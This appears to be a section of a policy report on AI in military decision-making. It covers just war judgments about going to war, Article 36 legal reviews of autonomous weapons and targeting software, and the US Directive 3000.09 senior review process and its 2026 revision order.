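Software may also come to inform the largest decision, whether to fight. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) examines two principles from the just war tradition that seem suited to calculation. A state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate into open war. Both principles require estimates of probability, which machines can produce.

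Renic acknowledges the case for such advice. Throughout history, leaders have overestimated their chances in war. Revenge, fear and groupthink distort their judgment. Experts also underestimate a country's chances, as many in Russia and the West did in February 2022 when they expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Advice from a system without pride or grievances might dissuade a government from fighting a hopeless war.

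His first doubt is about what the percentage would measure. Success for Ukraine could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. Past wars make poor training data because victory meant something different in each. Models can count tanks and money, but morale, will and luck are hard to quantify. Human advisers face the same problems, but these may be harder to notice when a machine gives its answer as a number.

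Renic's deeper worry is that calculation leads governments to ask the wrong question. American leaders in Vietnam had abundant statistics, including body counts, but neglected the country's history and culture. In Libya in 2011, a good model would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory, but the state fell apart. Under DeWees and colleagues' scheme, people would have assigned values to the possible outcomes and software would have estimated their probabilities. Renic argues that leaders must first work out what a just peace would look like and what sacrifices it may require, and a list of outcomes to be assigned values gives them little reason to start there.

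A president or cabinet would decide whether to go to war, so there would be a human in the loop in the fullest sense, with months to think. Horowitz and Scharre's requirement of an informed decision would still apply. If the briefing gives a 78% chance of success, the cabinet has to know what counted as success in the model.

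## Legal review of AI weapons and decision tools

Governments still disagree about what meaningful human control requires, but most have accepted a legal duty to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this check a legal review.

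When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, some states wanted an international body to judge new weapons. The proposal won little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons.

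### What states must review, and when

The duty to review a weapon begins long before it reaches the troops. The treaty mentions study, development, acquisition and adoption, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that a state must do some review at each stage. A light check is enough while engineers are exploring an idea, but development calls for a closer one. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review even if the seller's government has already done one, partly because the buyer may plan to use the weapon differently. Software made for the police needs a review as soon as the state decides it has a military use.

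The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers broadly agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the law defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacking with swarms of drones. "Means" is the most troublesome term, because the status of software that only gives advice largely depends on its definition.

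More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to review new weapons below 20. That figure is old and leaves out any state that reviews weapons without disclosing it. States that have publicly described reviews or rules for them include Australia, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Buchan knows of only two states outside the Protocol that hold reviews, Israel and the United States.

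The United States says it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the promise in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees that this promise creates a duty, but a narrower one than Article 36. He thinks it requires a check against the law of war before a weapon enters service, while Article 36 also requires checks during development and against every other rule of international law that binds the state.

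The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes American policy, which is fairly demanding. Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, and Directive 5000.01 requires an authorised attorney to conduct it when the Pentagon buys them. Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and a legal review is also one condition of the separate senior review. In the Army, the National Security Law Division conducts the reviews for the Judge Advocate General, the service's chief lawyer. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category.

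### A review of the tank hunter

Article 36 prescribes no review procedure, but Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes the usual one in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Reviewers first establish that the item needs a review, then check whether it is specifically banned, apply the general prohibitions on certain effects, and add any limits from national policy. The tank-hunting munition from the previous section shows where this procedure works and where it needs another step.

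The reviewers start with a description of the munition's sensor, recognition model and warhead, its intended targets, and the places where the force plans to use it. According to the ICRC's commentary, a state has to judge only the weapon's "normal or expected use", because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. If the description mentions only open desert, the reviewers therefore have no reason to ask about villages.

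Reviewers next check whether the weapon has prohibited effects. No treaty bans AI weapons as such, so most of this step concerns the warhead. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Reviewers could allow it against buildings and vehicles with nobody in or near them but forbid it against people, because burning them would cause unnecessary suffering. The tank hunter carries an ordinary explosive charge, so it passes this step easily.

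In the traditional procedure, reviewers then ask whether a force can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. They don't normally consider distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack, because those are the responsibility of the commander and the person firing. This makes sense for a rifle, which has no part in choosing the target, but the tank hunter selects its target after launch, without its commander. Copeland therefore proposes a "functional" step, in which reviewers identify the targeting rules that govern the software's task, obtain performance data for that task, and examine the legal risk in each setting where the force expects to use the weapon. They also decide how much human control the law requires in each setting and confirm who is responsible. Testers supply the data by running realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, the weather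 and the tactical situation. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, likewise conclude that a review of AI used in targeting has to include targeting law.

This step will often show that a weapon is lawful in some settings but not others, so the reviewers attach conditions. Buchan imagines a robot vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it drives fast over rough ground in the rain. The reviewers would give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it is accurate. For the tank hunter, the list might require daylight, open country and a recent search of the area for civilian traffic. The force can write such limits into its rules of engagement or operating procedures.

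The decision can be that the weapon is lawful, unlawful, or lawful with conditions. Australia's guide has standard wording for the last of these, and most AI weapons that pass will probably need it. Finally, the reviewers file a record. For a trained model, a useful record would identify the exact version and the settings in which testers tried it. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews discusses who should have access to the records. Access matters in practice for AI weapons because commanders need to know the conditions in order to follow them.

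### What machine learning changes

A good test result doesn't show a reviewer why a neural network did well. Buchan warns that a system may distinguish combatants from civilians very successfully in tests, but that without a technical explanation this compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The image model that identified wolves by detecting snow would have passed any test that used the same kind of photographs. An enemy can also exploit such weaknesses, for instance by altering a school bus's appearance so that the system identifies it as a military transport.

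The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) takes the strictest position on such systems. If the workings of an autonomous weapon are so opaque that the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the ICRC considers it "indiscriminate by nature", and the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Buchan instead puts the burden on the engineers to satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may limit it to use in defence, in stable surroundings or under constant human control, and should refuse approval if none of these limits is enough.

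The two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and good testing can support such a prediction even if nobody can explain each output. But the ICRC also wants users to understand and explain the weapon, and few modern recognition models would fully meet that demand.

The reviewers may also lack the evidence they need. The company that built the model often has the best performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent the state from getting that data. They compare buying military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product. A review procedure designed for a single purchase does not clearly cover later updates.

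### When a changed model needs a new review

Under most published rules, whether a change requires a new legal review depends on its size or effect. Australian defence staff, for example, must obtain one for a "materially modified" weapon.

Belgium reviews a weapon already in its arsenal if a modification alters its function. In the US Army, substantially changing a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, distinguishes "significant changes" from "minor changes" that leave the operational effects unchanged. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest applying that distinction to AI, though they admit the boundary is hard to draw.

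McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium that shows how hard legal review can be. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers respond with a software update.

Suppose the tank hunter has this problem, with numbers invented here for illustration. Before the update, its model wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Engineers retrain it overnight on pictures of tanks with tyres, and it finds the tanks again. But it now also matches 8 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, mostly farm trailers and lorries carrying tyres. If 500 civilian vehicles are in the search area, the expected number of false matches changes as follows:

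before: 500 × 0.001 = 0.5
after: 500 × 0.008 = 4

The update makes the munition's expected effects on civilians eight times worse, which should trigger a fresh review under the Army's rule or the Tallinn Manual's. An engineer could still call it minor in good faith, because the warhead, search time and intended target are the same. Nobody will know about the greater expected harm until someone tests the new model against civilian traffic, so a force that tests only the changes it has already judged significant will miss this case.

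Moving a weapon to a new theatre of war can matter as much as updating it. If the unit takes the original munition from the desert to a farming valley, the model's weights stay the same, so a rule about modifications may not apply. The need for a new review then depends on the conditions in the first approval. If they specify open desert, the commander needs a new review before she launches over the valley. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which participants wanted users and their lawyers to know these conditions, so that they could tell when a weapon needs another review and when ordinary legal advice is enough.

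Changes in the law also require a new review. If a state joins a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons, Buchan says, it must review its existing ones again.

Lawyers disagree about whether a new legal review should wait for a material change to the weapon. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, and gives the example of a drone made lighter to save fuel, which would not need one. The two approaches could have similar results for a model that changes only when engineers install an update. The Australian approach is safer for a model that keeps learning in the field, because there is no single update to trigger a new review.

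The main objection to legal review is that it is too slow. Forces may need to update a targeting model within hours, and McKee and Colclough call the Army's central legal office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, letting headquarters in each theatre approve modifications to a system that the central office has already reviewed, or creating a faster central board. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge for complex AI. Approval by theatre headquarters would best address that problem, provided the central office states in advance which tests a retrained model must pass.

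### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system does not injure anyone by itself, so whether it needs legal review depends on how broadly "means or method of warfare" is defined. Buchan adopts a common definition of means as equipment that is not a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. On that basis he excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, but includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which help analysts identify people and buildings to attack, even though people make the final decisions. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a terrain map can also show where launchers might be hidden, but the definition clearly covers a program that ranks targets.

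The ICRC's 2025 submission reaches a similar result on different grounds, treating AI that influences how forces use weapons as part of the method of warfare. The ICRC says states "must" review a decision-support system that is part of a weapon system or of the expected process for using that weapon system. For other AI involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it says only that states should consider a review, at least as good practice. A 2022 post on the ICRC's law blog goes further, calling for reviews of "technologies of warfare" in general, because the choice of unarmed technology can affect a military's capabilities as much as the choice of weapons.

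American practice is narrower. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. Software can still count as part of a weapon system if it is integral to it. Buchan puts Israel's Iron Dome air defence in this category because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. A program that sends a ranked list to an officer breaks that chain, so the approval step that governments add as a safeguard may also exempt the software from mandatory American review. Directive 5000.01 requires the information systems the Pentagon buys to comply with the law of war, but the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* describes the directive's review requirement as covering weapons and weapon systems.

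One can reasonably argue for a narrow rule, because militaries have used software for decades without much legal concern, and reviewing every program related to targeting would overwhelm the few lawyers who can do the work. Goussac and Liivoja recommend reviewing software if international law regulates what it does, regardless of how it is labelled. That is sensible policy, but it gives little leverage over a government that wants to do only what the treaty requires.

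A review of the program that ranks 40 targets for the officer would differ from the tank hunter's. The question about unnecessary suffering hardly arises. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how people behave when they use the system, including automation bias, so reviewers would have to examine the officer's working conditions as well as the code. They might ask whether the screen shows the evidence behind each rank and how old that evidence is. They could approve the program for a three-day planning cycle but not for dynamic targeting, where the officer has only minutes. If headquarters later used the list to choose people instead of vehicles, the ICRC's recommendation would require an updated review for that new use.

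### Questions a legal review leaves open

Goussac and Liivoja say that a finding that a weapon is unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using it. If the weapon is found lawful, officials may still reject it on ethical, strategic or technical grounds. Buchan states that Article 36 does not require an ethical review or a check against the principles that governments have adopted for responsible military AI.

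Legal reviewers can determine whether a machine that selects people distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough to comply with the law, but they cannot settle the objection from dignity, which is that being selected and killed by a machine wrongs even a soldier. Some lawyers would bring that question into the review through the Martens Clause, which they read as a separate duty on states. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this reading, and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told other governments in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds.

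A legal review also cannot fully settle proportionality, because it takes place before anyone knows the facts of an attack. Reviewers can warn that a system makes excessive civilian harm more likely, and can require a careful estimate for each attack, but the commander still has to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

### Secrecy, uneven practice and new guidance

States usually classify their legal reviews, and Buchan reports that this has made people doubt whether some governments carry them out rigorously, or at all. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say that few states have an established review practice and that no standard method exists. The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law* argues that Australia's safeguards are insufficient and criticises the government's reliance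 on Article 36 reviews.

Sanders and Copeland reply that a properly conducted review can still keep an inherently unlawful weapon out of service, or restrict one that is unreliable in some settings. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states publish how they conduct reviews even if they cannot publish the results. France has proposed that states exchange procedures and agree on best practices, and six states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, put forward a set of good practices in 2022. Sharing this information would help a government that wants to start reviewing, but it would not show whether a particular review was careful, and the state doing the review has often already paid for the weapon.

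Recent guidance mostly addresses the lack of a common method. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third in a series of expert meetings, which the Australian government convened in Geneva. Goussac, Liivoja and four colleagues have also listed good practices. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) collects realistic situations in which forces could use autonomous weapons for targeting. Reviewers could use such scenarios in Copeland's functional step.

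A broader manual on AI and the law of war is in preparation. Its organisers began with lethal autonomous weapons and then widened the scope, according to the *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. They plan to consult states and to record a range of reasonable legal views without promoting one. That may make the manual easier for governments to accept, but a state that reads "means of warfare" narrowly will probably find its own view included.

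## The US senior review of autonomous weapons

In the United States, the tank hunter needs more than a favourable legal review to enter service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the department commits to developing them and again before troops use them. The directive is a revision of the 2012 original. Michael Horowitz, who wrote about meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015, headed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision. He told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023).

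### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. The weapon needs a second round of approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

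Formal development starts fairly late. The biggest programmes enter it at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a product for production, and smaller ones after the preliminary design review, once engineers have finished maturing the technology. Before then, laboratories can do research, build prototypes and run experiments without these approvals. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the directive limits such work. He knows the text well, but he is also defending a directive his own office produced.

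Fielding covers any operational use of a weapon, including a prototype, however the department acquired it. A unit can test an experimental hunting drone on a range without senior approval, but it needs that approval to use the same prototype in war.

The 2023 revision also created a working group to support the senior officials. Ten offices send representatives, including the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and four offices that serve the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. All members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so the group has no outside experts. If a military service is unsure whether a weapon needs senior review, it can ask the group for advice. The group does not decide the outcome, and Breaking Defense quoted Horowitz as saying that the senior officials are still "ultimately making the call".

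### What the officials verify

At each stage the officials must verify seven things.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow that judgment, as well as careful and lawful use. |
| 2 | The weapon completes attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it stops or asks for more input. | Safety features and protection against tampering and cyberattack are in place. So is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. |
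| 3 | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets. | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. |
| 4 | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures. | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine on what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. |
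| 5 | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. |
| 6 | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles. | The use of AI in the weapon will be consistent with those principles. |
| 7 | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. | Lawyers have completed a legal review. |

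By the second round, officials should be looking at demonstrations instead of plans. However, the limits on time and area and the risk to bystanders are separate items only in the first round. Test results or the legal review could still reveal a problem with either, but it is odd that nobody has to verify separately that the finished weapon stays within its area.

The lists contain no numbers. In the previous section's invented example, the updated tank hunter wrongly matched 8 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. The officials could reasonably approve or reject it on that figure, because the directive requires only that testing be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended attack. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, which would mean never firing. The research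 under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive sets none. A single threshold would make little sense for both a desert and a city, but without one the result depends heavily on who holds the four posts.

The sixth check relies on an understaffed part of the Pentagon. It refers to the ethical principles and to a 2022 plan for putting them into practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division that helps manage education on the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. NPR was reporting on *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit also records that since August 2025 the chief AI officer has reported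 to the research under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The under secretary is one of the officials who must approve a weapon before development, and therefore now supervises a specialist whose office might object to the weapon's AI.

Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules. That is largely fair, since every weapon needs testing and a legal review. The review mainly adds a requirement that senior people look at the whole weapon before the department commits to developing it.

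### Four exempt uses

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review and go through the ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers.
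- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming a radar.

The three exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment, which can have a crew inside. A gun that fires at incoming missiles can qualify. The directive does not prohibit a gun that selects intruders on foot, but it requires senior review of one even if the gun defends a base and an operator is watching.

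The best-known exempt system is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode if more missiles arrive than a person can track. He says ordinary reviews are enough to ensure the safety of such defences, and the Navy's long experience with the gun supports him. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles looks looser, because it does not require the attack to be unusually fast or large. An uncrewed boat could therefore carry a gun that selects and fires at approaching drones while an operator watches, without any of the four officials approving it.

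### Three systems in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart to help officials determine whether a weapon needs senior review. The result depends heavily on how the directive defines its terms, as the following three systems show.

The first is a small attack drone. Its operator sees a tank and marks it on the screen. The enemy then jams the radio link, but software on the drone keeps the tank in view and steers the drone into it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected that particular tank and the software only tracked it. Under the flowchart, it goes through the ordinary acquisition process. The department still has to test the drone, review its legality and design it to allow appropriate human judgment.

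The drone would need senior review if the manufacturer added a setting that let it choose another tank after losing the first one. That setting would give the drone an autonomous mode, so the review would be required even if units rarely used it.

The definition is looser for missiles that find their target after launch, which count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. Such a missile could contain much the same hardware as an autonomous weapon. A commander who fires it at a tank that scouts saw two minutes ago is using it semi-autonomously, but one who fires it into a valley that probably contains some tanks is letting the missile select the target.

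The tank hunter is an autonomous weapon, even though its commander has limited it to one model of tank in one area. For it to be semi-autonomous, she would have to select a "specific target group". Under the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is only a type of target.

None of the exemptions applies either. The tank hunter attacks instead of defending, its commander cannot supervise it, and its warhead is kinetic and lethal, so it needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding. If the commander had a video link and a stop button, it would be an operator-supervised weapon, with a human on the loop, but it would still need both reviews because it is not defensive.

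The third system is the program that ranks 40 targets for an officer at headquarters. The flowchart doesn't apply to it, because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

The glossary's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, however, includes weapon systems that use autonomy to find possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or prioritise targets that the operator has selected. If the ranking program is part of a weapon system, such as the fire-control computer of an artillery battery, the directive's testing and design rules apply to it, but it doesn't need senior review as long as an operator selects the targets. The four officials therefore don't have to review the program whether or not it is part of a weapon system, even though its errors could affect far more strikes than a single munition's.

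### Modified weapons and urgent need

Under the directive, a weapon that has passed senior review may need another review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, intended targets, or expected enemy countermeasures change. This applies only if the new version differs so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval.

This is more specific than most of the rules for repeating a legal review. It specifies new operating environments as well as new algorithms, so it addresses both the tank hunter's move to a farming valley and its overnight retraining. But whether the original approval already covers the valley depends largely on how broad it was. An approval for "open and mixed terrain" might cover the valley, while one for open desert probably would not.

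This rule is also in some tension with the checks. Before fielding a weapon, the Pentagon must show that engineers can reprogram it rapidly. But a substantially different version needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, like a new weapon. Engineers might retrain a model overnight and then wait for two rounds of approval. A service could reasonably respond by requesting a broad approval at the start, which would give the reviewers less control over later changes.

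In cases of "urgent military need", the directive allows the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries to ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

In the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress added a requirement that the Pentagon notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the department may attach a classified annex. They recommend a further notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected. Otherwise, an emergency measure could continue for years without the committees looking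 at it again.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which a commander can exercise when she decides to launch the tank hunter into a particular area. It does not require a person to approve each attack, though officials have often described US policy as requiring such a "human in the loop." That phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional.

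The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the standard. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

Horowitz gives examples in which the human decision is further and further from the attack. The sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic can see that missiles are coming. In the next example, a pilot launches a future air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz then imagines uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identify the bombers and launch missiles at them, while the commander who authorised the mission remains responsible. He thinks all of these can involve appropriate human judgment, provided that the software has passed rigorous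 tests.

He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because ground combat presents so many different situations and possible targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, so the tank hunter is much easier to justify over an empty desert than over a valley full of farm vehicles. This is his own advice on applying the standard, and it is sensible, but the directive has no separate rule for crowded places.

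The Pentagon described the policy quite differently in June 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person must select each target. A weapon with that requirement is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the directive required a human in the loop for every weapon, almost none would need the review.

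Horowitz points out that "the loop" can mean the whole military operation, in which someone always authorises force and sends units into the field. Read more charitably, the official may have meant only that. But in this sense a person is also in the loop when a crew fires an unguided artillery shell, so the statement gives no information about what a person does after launching an autonomous weapon.

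Horowitz's main concern is that the misreading discourages the services from developing useful weapons. He suggests that officials talk about human responsibility instead of loops. This report adds the opposite concern, that people who hear that a human is always in the loop may believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

Nuclear weapons are an exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. That promise is separate from Directive 3000.09.

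### How often the Pentagon has used the review

Little information about the senior review is public. In 2019 the Pentagon's position was that no weapon had yet needed it. Four years later, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Congress should now know more than the public, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues say these reports must include weapons that received a waiver.

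There are several possible explanations for the 2019 statement. The weapons then in service may have been exempt, as most homing missiles and ship defences are. The services may also have avoided proposing anything that needed review. Horowitz recalls that many people in the Pentagon believed the original directive prohibited autonomous weapons.

A service could also have classified a doubtful weapon as semi-autonomous. The directive requires officials to document the decision that a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding, but doesn't require an independent check of that decision. The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need approval, and they can choose whether to consult the working group. The conflicting descriptions of Anduril's Altius drone matter because an attack drone with a human on the loop needs senior review, while one with a human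 in the loop is exempt.

Without a public count of applications, approvals and refusals, nobody outside the government can tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

### Criticism of the wording

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for failing to explain what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The directive does partly specify who determines it. The approving officials must verify that the design and training for a weapon that needs senior review allow such judgment, and that responsibility falls mainly on the developing service if the weapon is exempt. But the directive sets no minimum level that all of them must respect, so the criticism is largely right.

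The drafters regard this flexibility as a strength. Horowitz still argues, as he did with Scharre in 2015, that many existing weapons would not meet a stricter standard of control. That is a good reason not to require constant control of every weapon, but a weaker reason to leave the minimum level of control undefined for weapons that select their own targets.

Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2012 directive said weapons "shall" allow appropriate human judgment, which indicates an obligation, while the 2023 version says "will", which could be read as a prediction. An unnamed Pentagon official replied that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. The rest of the 2023 text gives this reply some support, because it uses "will" for many instructions that are plainly meant to be binding, including those on testing. But it also says that senior officials "must"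 approve certain weapons, so the style guide evidently allowed a stronger word. In practice, the verb probably matters less than the Pentagon's ability to rewrite its own directive.

Supporters of the revision mostly praised it for making the process easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found the flowchart and the working group helpful and saw no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the original's lack of clarity had cast doubt over new technology. In the Pentagon's announcement, a second, unnamed official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch wanted firmer limits, so a clearer route to approval did not address its main complaint.

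### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of it every year. The memorandum also replaced the previous administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and accused earlier governments of imposing "undue bureaucracy".

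The June memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, which includes preventing suppliers from disabling systems the armed forces depend on. In its introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that observers largely saw the rule on contracts as a response to the dispute.

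The memorandum does not specify what should change in Directive 3000.09. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it.

The memorandum could nevertheless make the directive stricter. It requires agencies to ensure that their AI is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can watch or recall the tank hunter during its 40 minutes in the air. On a strict reading, it is therefore not controllable and the Pentagon should not adopt it, though on a looser reading it would be enough to study the results afterwards and correct the software. The looser reading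 seems more likely to prevail, given the memorandum's emphasis on speed.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest available text. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this does not guarantee the public will see the new text.

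### Proposals for the update

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of recommendations from decision-support systems?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases and airspace?
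- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a system to cause friendly fire or civilian harm?
- What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Has the Pentagon briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often does it do so?
- Which staff work on reducing and responding to civilian harm from these systems, and does the group developing autonomous weapons have its own?

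The questions about allies rest on the risk of losing access to bases. If an American weapon kills civilians in a country that hosts US bases, that country's government may restrict or end their use. An enemy therefore has a reason to trick the weapon into doing so. For example, it could attach a radar reflector to a farm lorry in a host country so that a munition mistakes the lorry for a launcher. The political reaction could damage the United States more than the loss of the munition would. Even officials who care mainly about winning should therefore want careful testing.

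Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, before his deadline. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update, because he trusted the armed forces to prioritise reliable weapons and had helped write a directive that could adapt to new technology. He thought Congress could usefully put the central role of human decisions into law. Both chambers have been considering provisions on the subject.

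Other proposals concern the directive's scope. Just Security argues for clarifying the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Clearer definitions would help with hard cases such as the scattered tank formation, but they would not bring the officer's ranking program under senior review. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has proposed extending the directive to software that selects targets.

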